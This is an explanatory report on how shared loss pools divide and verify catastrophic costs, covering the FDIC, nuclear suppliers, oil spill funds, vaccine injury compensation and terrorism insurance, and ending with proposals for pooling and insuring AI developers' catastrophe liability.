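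Tangible equity is roughly the shareholders' stake in the bank, excluding items such as goodwill. The rate depends on examiners' ratings and on financial measures such as capital and loan quality. A bank can reduce its bill by becoming safer or by funding itself with more equity. It can also try to look better on the measures used to set the rate. Because the base is averaged over the quarter, it is harder for a bank to reduce its bill by shrinking the base for a day or two when a report is due.

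The FDIC is unusually well placed to use such a formula because its examiners can inspect a bank's books and it has evidence from hundreds of bank failures about which measures predict trouble.

It used a different formula after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. The government protected all their depositors, including those with more than $250,000, because it feared that runs would spread to other banks. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023) put the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors at $16.3 billion. To recover it, the agency charged other banks, for each of eight quarters,

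0.0336% × (uninsured deposits on 31 December 2022 − $5 billion).

A bank with $25 billion of uninsured deposits therefore owed $6.7 million a quarter, and one with less than $5 billion owed nothing. The charge applied only to the amount above $5 billion, so a bank just over that threshold owed very little, unlike a company just over the threshold in the asbestos bill.

The FDIC expected to charge 114 banking organisations. Reorg, a financial news service, reported that the 48 with more than $50 billion in assets would pay 95% of the total, and that Wells Fargo and other large banks had opposed the plan. Paul, Weiss' *FDIC Adopts Final Rule on Special Assessment Following March 2023 Bank Failures* records that the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, defended the plan on the ground that these kinds of banks had benefited most. A bank with many uninsured deposits is vulnerable to a run, so it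 gains when the government calms depositors elsewhere. But uninsured deposits do not show how well a bank manages its risks, so a careful bank with many business customers paid more than a careless one with few.

The charge was hard to avoid because the FDIC used deposits from before the failures, which banks could no longer change. That left merging or leaving the system. A bank that bought another after the rule took effect also took over its special assessment and its $5 billion deduction, so the merger did not change the total, as Davis Polk's *FDIC finalizes $16.3 billion special assessment* explains. According to Venable (2023), the rule also addressed banks that gave up their insurance, to avoid giving them an incentive to do so. The drawback of using a fixed past date is that banks could not reduce this charge by becoming safer. They could at most guess that uninsured deposits might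 cost them money again next time.

The FDIC also had to start collecting before it knew the final loss. By September 2025 its estimate was about $16.7 billion, according to Orrick (2025). To avoid collecting too much, the FDIC cut the last quarterly rate from 0.0336% to 0.0297% (FDIC 2025). It also promised the banks credit against their regular assessments if a lawsuit with Silicon Valley Bank's former parent, or the final winding up of the failed banks, showed they had overpaid. If they have paid too little, it can charge them again. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, called the 2023 rule flawed but supported these changes in a letter by Edgens.

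### The formula for nuclear suppliers

The US Department of Energy has spent far longer working out how to divide a much smaller bill. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, a treaty adopted in 1997, creates an international fund for nuclear accidents. The country where an accident happens pays the first 300 million special drawing rights, about $460 million in 2014. If that is not enough, all member countries contribute.

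The treaty's own formula is easy to apply. Each country owes 300 special drawing rights, or about $462 in 2014, for every megawatt of heat its reactors can produce. The countries together pay another 10% on top, which they divide according to their contributions to the United Nations. The Department calculated what the United States would owe if all 30 countries with nuclear power joined:

307,000 megawatts × $462 + 28% of $46.2 million = about $155 million.

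A cap would reduce this while the treaty had few members. With six, the United States would owe about $69 million.

In the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, Congress required American nuclear suppliers to repay this money when the accident happens abroad and the Price-Anderson Act does not cover it. The treaty protects suppliers from lawsuits that could otherwise cost them far more. Congress wanted a "risk-informed" formula within three years, based on factors such as what a product is for and how dangerous its failure would be.

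The Department published two possible formulas in the Federal Register's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Contingent Cost Allocation* (2014). One would charge suppliers by product. The Department would list the most safety-critical items as primary and less critical ones as secondary, and then calculate

exposure = 2 × primary sales + 1 × secondary sales

payment = US bill × supplier's exposure ÷ all suppliers' exposure.

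In the Department's example, a supplier has sold $4 million of primary items and $2 million of secondary ones, so its exposure is $10 million. If the industry's total exposure is $500 million, the supplier owes 2% of a $150 million bill, or $3 million.

The other formula would first divide the bill among four sectors.

| Sector | Share of the bill | Measure | Sales that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead suppliers of whole plants | 50% | Number of plants | 1960 to 2007 |
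| Equipment and technology | 25% | Value | From 2008 |
| Nuclear material and its transport | 15% | Quantity | From 2008 |
| Services | 10% | Value | From 2008 |

Within each sector, work connected with power plants and fuel reprocessing would count double. A company that had supplied one reactor would have an exposure of 2. If its sector's total exposure were 50, the company would owe 4% of the sector's $75 million, or $3 million.

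Under either formula, only the company that held the export licence or authorisation would pay, and only for goods and services related to safety. The Department was considering exempting suppliers with less than $1 million of exposure, or all small businesses, though not the lead suppliers of plants. A supplier could pay in full within 60 days or in instalments over five years with interest. If it did neither, it would face a penalty of up to twice the amount it owed.

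### Why the suppliers objected

Eleven organisations had commented when the Department first asked for advice in 2010. They all supported the treaty, but several objected to paying for it. Some said the charge would put American companies at a disadvantage abroad, and one suggestion was that Congress should remove it. Many said that nobody had the data to rate the risks of different products. Parts makers added that they often could not tell whether a customer had built their parts into something for export.

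The Department dealt with the last problem by charging only the exporter, which knows where the goods are going and can negotiate with its suppliers to recover some of the cost. This is practical, but it would let a manufacturer avoid a direct bill by selling through another company. Some commenters also wanted to count only recent sales, perhaps from the previous five years. The Department replied that this would spare the companies that built most of the world's reactors decades ago, although it admitted that records going back to 1960 might be hard to find.

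The Department had a weaker answer on the risk ratings. It based its weights on its own experience and expertise, and commenters offered few numbers of their own. The choice of weights can change each company's share substantially. Suppose two companies have equal sales, but one sells only primary items and the other only secondary items. The first owes 67% of their combined bill if primary items are weighted 2 to 1 over secondary items, and 91% if they are weighted 10 to 1. Accidents of this kind are so rare that there is little evidence for choosing between those ratios.

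Neither formula would reward a careful supplier. Two companies with equal sales of the same kind of valve would owe the same, even if one had a much worse record of defects. Where the formula uses value, a company that charged more for a better valve would owe more. The proposals are closer to a two-rate charge on sales than to the FDIC's ratings of individual banks.

All the commenters wanted a cap on each supplier's payment. The Department suggested 5% or 25% of the bill, or a fixed sum such as $25 million, with any shortfall passed to suppliers still below the cap. But suppliers must cover the whole US contribution, so if every supplier reached the cap, they would all have to pay more. With a 5% cap, this would always happen if there were fewer than 20 suppliers. Such a cap protects a large supplier from paying most of the bill, but suppliers still could not know the most they might owe.

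Sixteen companies and industry groups commented on the 2014 proposal. In 2016 the Department of Energy proposed collecting more data from the industry and held a workshop on how to do it. The latest step listed in the Department's docket is a report to Congress in February 2018. In February 2025 the rule was still under development, more than fourteen years after the deadline. The treaty has been in force since April 2015, so a severe accident in another member country could leave the US government owing money that it had no agreed way to recover from suppliers.

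## How does a pool decide that a loss is covered and check the claims?

Before a pool can divide the bill, someone has to decide whether a covered event happened, whether it caused a particular claimant's loss, and how much the claimant should get. After an oil spill, for example, a hotel owner may have to show that the oil came from a ship covered by the treaty, that the oil rather than a wet summer kept guests away, and how much profit the hotel lost as a result.

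Even the first decision can take years. In June 2018 the *Bow Jubail* hit a jetty in Rotterdam and leaked fuel oil into the harbour. Nobody disputed the source of the oil, but the ship could carry either oil or chemicals and had no cargo aboard, so its owner argued that it didn't count as an oil tanker under the treaty. The Dutch courts made their final ruling against the owner on this point in 2023.

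### Kinds of trigger

For a guaranty association, the covered event is an insurer's insolvency. A judge's liquidation order sets its date, and nobody has to decide what caused it. But the order may come long after the insurer got into financial trouble.

A monetary threshold is less objective than it seems. Someone has to add up the losses first, which can take a long time, as PG&E's wait over the Kincade fire showed. A company that settles its own claims also has some control over when it reaches the threshold.

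Waiting for a court judgment lets both sides test the evidence, but it is usually the slowest route. Spain's Supreme Court, for example, set the damages for the *Prestige* oil spill sixteen years after the tanker sank.

An official declaration can settle, for thousands of claimants at once, whether an event qualifies, but it gives one official power over large sums of other people's money. Examples are the Treasury's certification of a terrorist attack and the NRC's finding of an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which reduces what victims have to prove.

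| Trigger | Example | Who decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | Guaranty associations | A state court | Comes late |
| Monetary threshold | California and Florida funds | Whoever adds up the losses | Totals can take years to settle |
| Court judgment | Disputed oil spills | National courts | Slow and expensive |
| Official declaration | Terrorism programme | The Treasury Secretary | Depends on one official's judgment |
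| Accepted individual claim | Vaccine programme | The government or a special court | Someone has to examine every case |

Pools often combine these. The terrorism programme pays only after an official declaration and only if losses exceed a threshold.

### What an oil spill claimant has to show

The 1992 Fund handles claims from fishermen, hotels, clean-up contractors and governments in more than a hundred countries. The IOPC Funds' *Claims information pack* explains that the Fund's members think a uniform reading of the treaties is essential and have adopted common criteria for deciding which claims qualify. Claimants must have lost or spent the money and be able to quantify the amount. The contamination must have caused the loss, and the link between the two must be reasonably close.

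A fisherman with oil on his nets can easily show that link. A restaurant that lost customers may own nothing the oil touched, so assessors consider how close it is to the polluted coast, how much of its business depends on that coast, and whether it could have found other customers.

Clean-up costs must also be reasonable. The funds take into account that crews at sea have to decide quickly, but they don't accept a cost merely because a government ordered the work.

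Claimants must prove the amount of their loss with evidence such as till receipts, invoices, tax accounts, photographs or letters from customers cancelling bookings, and send original documents with the claim form. This is easier for a hotel than for a fisherman who sells his catch for cash and may have few records.

Checking thousands of small claims is different work from checking a few large ones. The *Terranova* sank in Manila Bay in July 2024. By November 2025, two local offices had received 34,832 claims, according to IOPC Funds (2025). Staff had registered 21,028 of these, worth 736 million pesos, an average of about 35,000 pesos ($600). Inspecting a loss in person could easily cost more than the claim. The ship's insurer, Steamship Mutual, had submitted $12.6 million in clean-up claims, roughly as much as all the registered local claims combined.

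In 2012 some member governments worried that large numbers of small claims made fraud more likely. IOPC Funds (2012) records a proposal to have claimants declare that their claims truly reflected their losses. The claims manual now contains such a declaration, and the funds reserve the right to report false documents to national authorities. The funds cannot prosecute anyone themselves, so deterrence depends on local law enforcement.

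Claimants normally have three years from the damage to protect their rights in court, and nobody can sue more than six years after the incident. Negotiating with the fund does not stop the clock. After the *Bow Jubail* spill, the 1992 Fund had to tell some claimants that notifying it was not enough and that they should have sued by 23 June 2024. ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* (2025), from an association of spill-response specialists, shows how far the other claims from what appears to be the same spill had got by November 2025:

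| Stage | Claims | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Filed with the court's assessor | 44 | €30.8 million, plus $1.92 million and a small sum in Norwegian kroner |
| Assessed by the fund's experts | 20 | €9.3 million |
| Paid | 19 | €5.82 million |

More than seven years after the accident, the experts had not yet started on some of the largest claims, from the Dutch state and the port authority.

### Paying part of every claim

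Even a claimant with perfect records may get only part of the loss if valid claims exceed the fund's limit. The fund cannot know the right fraction until it knows the total, but fishermen cannot wait for that. It therefore starts with a cautious payment:

initial share = money available ÷ highest likely total of valid claims.

Suppose a fund has $200 million and expects valid claims of $250 million to $400 million. It pays 50% of each assessed claim at first. If the total turns out to be $250 million, it tops everyone up to 80%. Had it paid 80% from the start and received $400 million of claims, it would have run out of money before paying anything on more than a third of the claims by value. Recovering part of the money from thousands of fishermen would have been very difficult.

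After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999, the fund at first paid only part of each claim. Liability Risk and Insurance's *More Erika payments* reports that the fund raised the share from 60% to 80% after VAT records clarified the losses of many small tourist businesses. It later paid claims in full, partly because the French government and the oil company Total promised to collect on their own claims last.

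The victims of the *Prestige*, which sank off north-west Spain in November 2002, fared much worse. About €171.5 million was available from the shipowner and the 1992 Fund together. In December 2018 Spain's Supreme Court awarded €1.439 billion, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2023). The award included environmental damage as such, which the court agreed the fund did not have to cover. The fund gave the lower court a list of what it owed Spanish claimants, pro-rated at 15.22%, so a business with a valid loss of €10,000 was due €1,522 from the fund. It paid the court its last €27.2 million, after keeping back about €800,000 for possible claims in France and Portugal.

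The Spanish courts also held the ship's insurer liable for up to $1 billion, and the two sides have since fought in the English courts over whether Spain can collect. The case was still on the IOPC Funds' agenda in November 2025, 23 years after the sinking.

The fund was too small to pay these claimants in full, even though it assessed their claims accurately. Governments adopted the Supplementary Fund in 2003, after the *Erika* and *Prestige* spills, according to MarineLink. Claimants in states that have joined it are therefore much less likely to receive only 15% of their assessed losses.

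### The vaccine programme and its list of injuries

In the US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, cause is harder to establish than it is for visible oil on a beach, because a seizure after a vaccination may look exactly like one that would have happened anyway.

Congress created the programme in 1986, when lawsuits were driving vaccine makers out of the market. An excise tax on vaccines pays for the awards. The tax is 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so it comes to $2.25 for a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In return, the law shields manufacturers from most lawsuits, as the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes.

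A claimant files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Judges called special masters, from an office within the US Court of Federal Claims, hear the petition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). The claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The claimant must normally file within three years of the first symptom, and the injury must usually have lasted more than six months, unless it led to surgery in hospital or death.

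The Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which symptoms must begin. Revisions in 2017 added shoulder injuries that start within 48 hours of an injection, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, if it starts 3 to 42 days after a seasonal flu vaccine. A claimant who meets the Table's terms need not prove that the vaccine caused the injury. To defeat the claim, the government must show that something else more likely than not caused it. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the programme, says that conditions go on the Table for policy reasons as well as scientific ones.

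For any other injury, the claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it or made it significantly worse. Since *Althen*, a 2005 appeals court decision, this has required a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. This burden is heavier than the Table's, but lighter than many scientists would set, because the claimant doesn't need a published study that confirms the theory.

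HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) gives the results for petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 and since decided:

| Outcome | Petitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The government conceded | 4,010 | 27% |
| The two sides settled | 6,506 | 43% |
| The court ruled for the claimant | 534 | 4% |
| Dismissed | 3,920 | 26% |

The most common outcome is a settlement, in which nobody decides whether the vaccine caused the injury. The 11,050 awards are therefore a poor count of vaccine injuries. They amount to about two per million doses distributed, although HRSA's own summary gives the rate as one per million.

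Success rates vary widely by vaccine. Claimants received money in 86% of decided flu vaccine cases but only 25% of decided HPV vaccine cases. This is probably partly because flu petitions often involve shoulder injuries and Guillain-Barré syndrome, which are on the Table, while HPV petitions more often involve unlisted conditions.

Since 1988 the programme has awarded compensation on 13,310 petitions and dismissed 13,360. Almost a third of the dismissals came in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, and most of those were of claims that vaccines had caused autism. The special masters had tried six of these claims as test cases and rejected them all. More recent claimants have done better, with 85% of the 1,713 decisions between June 2024 and November 2025 leading to compensation (Pearlman 2025, *Report from the Department of Justice*).

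The programme is slower than Congress intended. The average case takes two to three years, although a claimant who has no decision after 240 days can withdraw and sue the manufacturer. Lawyers receive a growing share of the money because the programme pays claimants' legal costs, even for many petitions that fail.

| Fiscal year | Awards paid | Average award | Legal fees and costs as a share of spending |
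|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 508 | $402,000 | 9% |
| 2025 | 1,037 | $138,000 | 31% |

Smaller awards explain much of the change, since a modest shoulder injury can need nearly as much legal work as a serious one. Paying losing claimants' lawyers gives people with difficult cases a chance to be heard, but it also makes weak petitions cheap to file.

Most claims over Covid-19 vaccines have gone to a separate federal scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. It has no special masters, pays no legal fees and generally requires a claim within one year. By 1 June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, or less than 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Some claims failed because claimants did not send medical records, so the standard of proof is not the only reason for its lower approval rate than the older programme's.

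### When is it better to presume the cause?

Individual proof can fail even when the science is good. Suppose 10 people in a million develop an illness during a certain month, and 15 in a million do if they have been exposed to some product. The product caused 5 of the 15 cases, but nothing distinguishes those patients from the other 10. For each patient, the probability that the product was responsible is

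(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*,

where *R* is the rate of illness with the product divided by the rate without it. Here *R* is 1.5, so the probability is one third. If every patient must show that the product was more likely than not to blame, all 15 lose, including the 5 it harmed.

If the product instead triples the rate, to 30 in a million, the probability that it caused any one patient's illness rises to two thirds. All 30 patients can then win, including the 10 who would have fallen ill anyway. A presumption of causation would pay everyone in both examples. Paying each patient a third of the loss in the first example and two thirds in the second would make the total payout right, but it would underpay everyone the product harmed.

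In other cases, an investigator can tell genuine claims from unrelated ones, but investigating costs money. Suppose a fund receives 1,000 claims for $100,000 each, and its investigators approve 80% of the genuine claims and 10% of the unrelated ones.

| Genuine claims | Method | Genuine claims unpaid | Unrelated claims paid | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Presumption | 0 | 400 | $100 million |
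| 600 | Individual proof | 120 | 40 | $52 million |
| 100 | Presumption | 0 | 900 | $100 million |
| 100 | Individual proof | 20 | 90 | $17 million |

With 600 genuine claims, investigating saves $48 million in awards, or $48,000 a claim. If experts and lawyers cost more than that per claim, the fund would spend less by paying everyone, and 120 more genuine victims would be paid. With only 100 genuine claims, investigating saves money as long as it costs less than $83,000 a claim.

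Those costs are plausible. In the 2025 fiscal year, the vaccine programme spent $63.8 million on claimants' legal fees and costs, or about $61,000 for each award it paid, excluding the government's own lawyers and experts.

A presumption works best when it is narrow enough to exclude most unrelated claims. The 48-hour limit for shoulder injuries does this and costs almost nothing to check, because a medical record usually shows when the pain began. A broad presumption would also attract claims that people would not make if they had to prove the cause, so the fund could not assume that the number of claims would stay at 1,000.

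### What counts as terrorism

In the US terrorism programme, most of the difficulty lies in the first of the three decisions. Insurers assess policyholders' claims much as they would after a fire, but the federal government shares the cost only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the event as an act of terrorism.

Congress set up the programme in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led insurers to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, but businesses can decline it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the current terms.

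| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Certification | The attack must cause at least $5 million of property and casualty insurance losses |
| Trigger for federal payments | Insured losses from certified attacks must exceed $200 million in a year |
| Each insurer's deductible | 20% of its premiums in the eligible lines the year before |
| Losses above the deductible | The Treasury pays 80% and the insurer 20% |
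| Limit | $100 billion a year for insurers and the Treasury together |

If losses pass $100 billion, the Treasury works out what share of each loss insurers must pay.

Suppose one insurer collected $5 billion of eligible premiums last year and suffers all $3 billion of the insured losses from an attack. It pays the first $1 billion and 20% of the remaining $2 billion, for a total of $1.4 billion. The Treasury pays the other $1.6 billion.

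The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance, but it has to recoup money after smaller attacks. In 2026, recoupment is compulsory if insurers' own losses for the year are below $58.7 billion. The Treasury must then collect 140% of the amount it has to recoup, through a surcharge on commercial policies. In this example, it would need $2.24 billion. Eligible premiums were $327 billion in 2025, so a surcharge of about 0.7% for one year would raise enough. Businesses that had declined terrorism cover would pay it too. After a very large attack, the Treasury may choose to leave some of the cost with taxpayers.

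Insurers, excluding those that firms set up to insure themselves, earned about $64.1 billion in premiums for terrorism cover from 2003 to 2025. The federal backstop has never paid a claim. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that no certified attack had triggered it by September 2026.

To certify an event, the Secretary must find that it was violent or dangerous, that it caused damage in the United States or in a few places linked to the country, such as an American ship, and that those responsible meant to coerce the public or the government. Acts in a war declared by Congress do not count, except for workers' compensation. Motive can be hard to establish quickly, especially after a cyberattack. The Treasury's modelling suggests that, once every 50 to 100 years, a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system could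 cause enough losses to reach the $200 million trigger. Even if the Secretary established who was responsible and why, some large insurers might get nothing because their losses would be smaller than their deductibles.

### The Boston Marathon bombing

Two bombs killed three people at the finish line of the Boston Marathon in April 2013. Insurers thought the bombing was plainly a terrorist attack, but the Treasury never certified it. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), from the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, explains that officials reviewed the event internally but didn't tell the public that they were reviewing it or that they had stopped.

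The reason turned out to be that the eligible losses were too small. State officials put insured losses in the eligible lines at $2.1 million, below the $5 million minimum. Most of the insured cost was medical, and health insurance is outside the programme. Insurance Journal's *A Look Back at Boston Marathon Bombing Insurance Claims* (2023) gives projected health care costs of about $22.8 million for 1,702 people. Seventeen months after the bombing, a Treasury spokesperson would say only that the Secretary had "not determined" that it was an act of terrorism.

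Certifying the Boston bombing would not have brought any federal money, because losses were far below the $200 million trigger. Insurance Journal pointed out in 2015 that some affected businesses could have lost their claims if the Treasury had certified it, because many policies sold to businesses that decline terrorism cover exclude only *certified* acts.

Insurers wanted a timely decision on certification because state law and their own policies set deadlines for paying claims. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The Process for Certifying an “Act of Terrorism”* (2015) reports that seven of nine commenters favoured a time limit, with suggestions ranging from under 30 days to 90. The department refused to set one because the decision is final and a criminal investigation might not have established the motive by then. Britain's Treasury has 21 days to decide after a formal request. The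 limit was 10 days until 2015, when it was extended to give the police more time.

Besides slow communication, GAO found that nobody had written down the agencies' roles. The Treasury expected the Department of Homeland Security to help supply information about an attack, but Homeland Security officials thought this was the Justice Department's job.

In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 for a bill that would set a deadline for certifying an attack, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). The U.S. Congress' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Treasury Secretary 90 days after announcing a review to certify an attack. The Secretary could extend the deadline to a year after the damage if information was lacking, but could not certify the attack after the deadline. The minimum loss for certification would rise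 to $10 million in 2029.

This would end the uncertainty for insurers once a review had begun. But the bill sets no deadline for starting a review, and it doesn't require the Treasury to say when it has decided not to review an event. After an attack like the one in Boston, insurers could still not know whether the Treasury would review it.

TRIA expires at the end of 2027, and the Senate passed its own extension in September. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* that both versions would run for seven more years but differ on key thresholds.

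### Who employs the adjusters, and who can overrule them

The people who assess a claim usually work for someone who will have to pay it. After an oil spill, the fund and the shipowner's insurer often hire the same surveyors and fisheries experts, so claimants don't have to prove their losses twice. Both payers save money if the experts' estimate is low. Claimants can reject the offer and go to a national court, though few people with a $600 claim will find that worthwhile.

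An insurer with a backstop may instead have an incentive to overpay claims. Once it has passed its deductible under the terrorism programme, each extra $100 it pays a policyholder costs it only $20, and the Treasury covers the rest. It may therefore prefer to please a large customer. The 20% share gives it some reason to resist inflated claims, and the Treasury reviews its requests for payment. How well these checks would work is unknown, since the government has never had to use its claims system.

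In the vaccine programme, government medical staff review each petition and government lawyers can oppose it, but special masters who work for neither side decide disputed cases. The programme also publishes lists of new petitions, such as HRSA's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program; List of Petitions Received* (2026), and outsiders can submit evidence about whether something other than the vaccine caused an injury.

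A claimant who loses can ask a judge of the Court of Federal Claims to review the decision and then go to a federal appeals court. Claimants can also turn down an award and sue the manufacturer, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot argue the vaccine's design was defective.

The Treasury Secretary's decision on certification has no such check. By law, the Secretary cannot delegate it and courts cannot review it. After an attack, a shop owner who had declined terrorism cover could still dispute the wording of the policy, but could not ask a judge to overturn the Secretary's decision that the attack was terrorism.

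## What loss pools have been proposed for AI?

An AI catastrophe could cost far more than insurers will cover. The same kind of gap led governments to create pools for nuclear reactors and oil spills. Several lawyers and insurance specialists have proposed ways to close the gap for AI developers. Some of their plans would make developers pay for one another's disasters, while others rely on insurers, investors or taxpayers.

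### What AI companies can insure in 2026

The largest AI developers hold standard business insurance, such as general liability and cyber policies. Insurers that specialise in AI think these companies are accumulating potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Cover written specifically for AI is far smaller. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, or 0.5% of a $10 billion liability.

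George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but nobody sells that much. He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic, which would be a buyer, gives a similar warning in its share offering documents. The National Law Review quotes the company as saying that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list many risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast.

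Most of the AI cover that businesses have is accidental. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk sits in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. Insurers never priced that risk, and some are now removing the cover. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) describes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley for any claim over the use, deployment or development of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that exclusions will cause more disputes and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

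According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers could offer businesses cover in the billions by 2030 if they share incident data and agree on standards. But the report forecasts that the worst risks, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or a loss of human control over AI systems, will need purpose-built institutions.

### Rivals pay what the developer cannot

Friedman proposes "shared residual liability", modelled on the guaranty associations. Once a court finds a frontier developer liable for a catastrophe, that developer pays until it has nothing left. The other frontier developers pay the rest, with riskier companies owing more.

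In the earlier example of six firms, the one at fault caused $8 billion of harm and could pay $3 billion, so the other five would each owe $1 billion if they split the shortfall equally. If the firm at fault had bought another $2 billion of insurance, the shortfall would be $3 billion and each of the others would owe $600 million. Developers would therefore want their competitors to be well insured.

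Making the responsible developer pay until it is bankrupt keeps its own money at stake for as long as possible. But Friedman worries that bankruptcy could destroy a developer that is close to a safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous competitor buy its technology and hire its staff. The law could instead make rivals start paying once damages exceed a fixed sum or some percentage of what the developer can pay, or when a designated official decides. If the threshold were half of what the developer could pay, the developer in the example would owe $1.5 billion and its rivals $1.3 billion each. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as a loan that the developer repays over time. An official who could save a developer from bankruptcy at its rivals' expense would face heavy lobbying from both sides.

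Friedman's essay sets no limit on what the rivals could owe. That is good for victims, but a large enough disaster could bankrupt the whole industry. Developers would probably object to an unlimited bill for the same reason that American Nuclear Insurers thought utilities would. A cap would be easy to add but would leave some victims unpaid.

The plan leaves existing liability rules unchanged. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, presents this as an advantage because lawmakers could combine the plan with insurance or with any reform of liability law. But Friedman concedes that if courts rarely find developers liable, their rivals have little to fear. Friedman also expects developers to form a mutual to protect themselves from the assessments, as many large American law firms have done for malpractice claims. An antitrust exemption would let developers agree on safety practices without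 breaking competition law.

### Capped liability and compulsory insurance

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) borrows more directly from nuclear law. The plan applies to "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat or the people and things affected. The category resembles the NRC's "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", but it would also include a near miss that did only modest damage. The developer would be strictly liable for the harm, and victims could not hold anyone else liable.

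Trout argues that a cap on liability need not favor developers. A company worth $50 billion cannot pay more than that, however large its legal liability. If the law capped liability at $100 billion and required the company to insure the $50 billion it could not pay itself, victims could collect twice as much. The company would also have to pay premiums for harm it could otherwise ignore. Trout doubts that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly lead them to reduce their activity.

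Insurance would be compulsory partly because the fastest-moving companies may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium turns a distant and uncertain loss into a bill they have to pay now. Trout expects that insurers would have to pool their capital to offer the cover, as the members of American Nuclear Insurers do. The insurers would then share the loss, and developers would contribute only through their premiums.

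The paper doesn't specify how much insurance developers must buy, though setting that amount is the hardest part of the plan. After nearly seventy years, American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers, offers $500 million per site. A similar pool for AI would cover about 0.25% of a $200 billion disaster.

### A government fee for each training run

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a separate AI Disaster Insurance Program for risks that no insurer could bear. The government would promise to pay for a disaster and would charge developers in advance. Any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run.

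The fee would reflect both the cost of possible disasters and their probability. A government agency would estimate the cost, and the probability would come from a survey of experts, including the developers. If a run had a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $100 million, and the fee would be about the same. Trout contrasts this with the old federal indemnity for reactors, whose fee depended only on a plant's maximum power, so operators could not reduce it by running the plant more safely.

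Trout would spend the fees on programmes in the public interest, especially safety research, rather than keep them to pay victims. Developers would contribute to the research projects they liked, and the government would add money under a method called quadratic funding. In its standard form, a project receives

(√*a* + √*b* + √*c* + …)²,

where *a*, *b*, *c* and so on are the individual contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which the government supplies $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the project receives only that $4 million. The method directs public money to research that several developers find useful. It is also easy to abuse if developers agree to support each other's projects, and there would be only a few of them, so Trout recommends safeguards against collusion.

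The state bears the loss, so competitors would not pay for one another's disasters, and the fee works more like a tax on dangerous training runs. It could discourage a run that threatened human extinction, although Trout admits that no government could compensate anyone afterwards.

### Pushing developers into a mutual

In a 2025 article, Trout considers what kind of legal requirement to buy insurance would do the most good. Trout thinks a broad rule making many AI businesses each buy about $100 million of cover would achieve little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and the largest companies would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure and have little reason to question their owners' decisions. Microsoft and Alphabet already have captives.

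Trout prefers a narrower rule with much higher coverage limits. It would apply only to named catastrophic risks and the few companies at the frontier, but each company would need cover of around $2 billion or more. Policies could not exclude biological weapons, failures of critical infrastructure or similar dangers. Insurers would need a strong financial rating, and a captive insurer that covered only its own parent company would not qualify.

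Nobody sells such a policy. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, but that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. Ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Trout therefore wants the government to give developers the chance to form a mutual and keep any surplus. If they didn't, the government would make insurance companies provide the cover through a joint underwriting association, a body in which insurers share a risk that none of them wants alone. Developers would pay higher premiums to the association than to a mutual, which would give them a reason to form one.

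In a mutual, one developer's premiums help pay for another's accident. Suppose five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at an annual premium of 8% of the limit, a rate taken from the quotes for smaller policies. Each would pay $160 million a year, for a total of $800 million, so one $2 billion claim would use up two and a half years of premiums. If the accident happened in the first year, the mutual would need at least $1.2 billion from its members' capital or from reinsurers. The joint underwriting association would put insurance companies' capital at risk instead.

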